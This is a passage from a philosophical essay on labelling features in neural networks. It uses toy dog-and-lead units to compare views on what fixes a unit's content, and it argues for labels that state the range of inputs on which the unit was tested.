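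This excludes some odd contents without appealing to naturalness, and it's a useful check on networks because we can find out whether anything in a network's input carries information about the date. It also helps with the units that have weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Both compare a weighted sum with 0.5, and we have to know which input carries information about dogs to explain what they contribute. But the unit with weights (0.6, 0.6) sends the same signal for a dog alone and a lead alone, so later layers can read out only that at least one is present. Heemskerk's restriction therefore seems to give it the content "dog or lead", so that responding to a lead alone is no longer an error. He allows some indeterminacy when the competing descriptions pick out the same phenomena, but "dog" and "dog or lead" don't.

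Heemskerk also treats more ordinary labels as glosses than one might expect from a critic of Egan. Chang and Tsao define "shape" precisely enough to vary it in experiments, but they never define "face" this way, so he concedes that describing these cells as representing faces is only a gloss. By that standard, "dog" is also a gloss if the interpreter has only read the inputs that activate a feature most strongly.

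A label that is useful for one purpose can fail badly for another. Suppose a website for pet owners labels the unit with weights (0.1, 0.9) "dog", because every dog in its 1,000 test pictures is on a lead and the label produces no errors there. An animal shelter then uses the unit to look for stray dogs in 200 pictures, each showing a dog without a lead. Based on the label, the shelter expects 200 responses, but the unit gives none.

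Someone might object to Egan that scientists use labels to make predictions outside the study that introduced them, which would be surprising if labels were only aids to communication. She can answer that the predictions succeed when the relations between the feature and its inputs also hold in the new setting. The website had evidence only about what the unit did on pictures where dogs and leads go together. The shelter could have known this if the label had included it.

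### What to write for the two-input unit

These views lead to different labels for the same unit. In the table, the interpreter first has only pictures with both a dog and a lead or with neither, and then tests the unit on dogs alone and leads alone.

| View | Before the test | After it, weights (0.1, 0.9) | After it, weights (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more natural property | "dog" | "lead" | "dog", with errors on leads alone |
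| Leave the content unsettled | "dog" or "lead", no fact which | "lead" | "dog" or "lead", no fact which |
| Choose by purpose and state the range | "dog, where every dog is on a lead" | "lead, with or without a dog" | "dog, but also fires at leads alone" |

The entries in the third column assume that the unit's own responses count towards its content. If only the annotators' aims count, the test changes nothing, and an interpreter who doesn't know those aims has to leave the content unsettled. The last entry for the first view also assumes a large enough penalty on disjunctions, because a small one would make the label "dog or lead".

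Before the test, a one-word label makes a definite prediction about dogs without leads, and the interpreter has no evidence for it. The label "dog or lead" is more cautious about meaning, but a reader may take it to say that either alone makes the unit fire. That would be false of the unit with weights (0.4, 0.4), which has the same record in training but fires at neither alone. A label that states its range avoids both problems, and people who disagree about what fixes content can all accept it as a record of what the unit did.

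Such a label could read: "Dog. Active on all 100 pictures of dogs on leads and on none of 100 pictures with neither. Not tested on dogs without leads or leads without dogs." The counts matter because even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the kinds of picture tested. A unit that missed 3 per cent of dogs on leads would still respond to all 100 about one time in twenty. So the interpreter can be fairly confident that the unit misses no more than about 3 per cent of such pictures, provided that new ones come from the same source. The 200 results give no estimate of how often the unit responds to dogs without leads.
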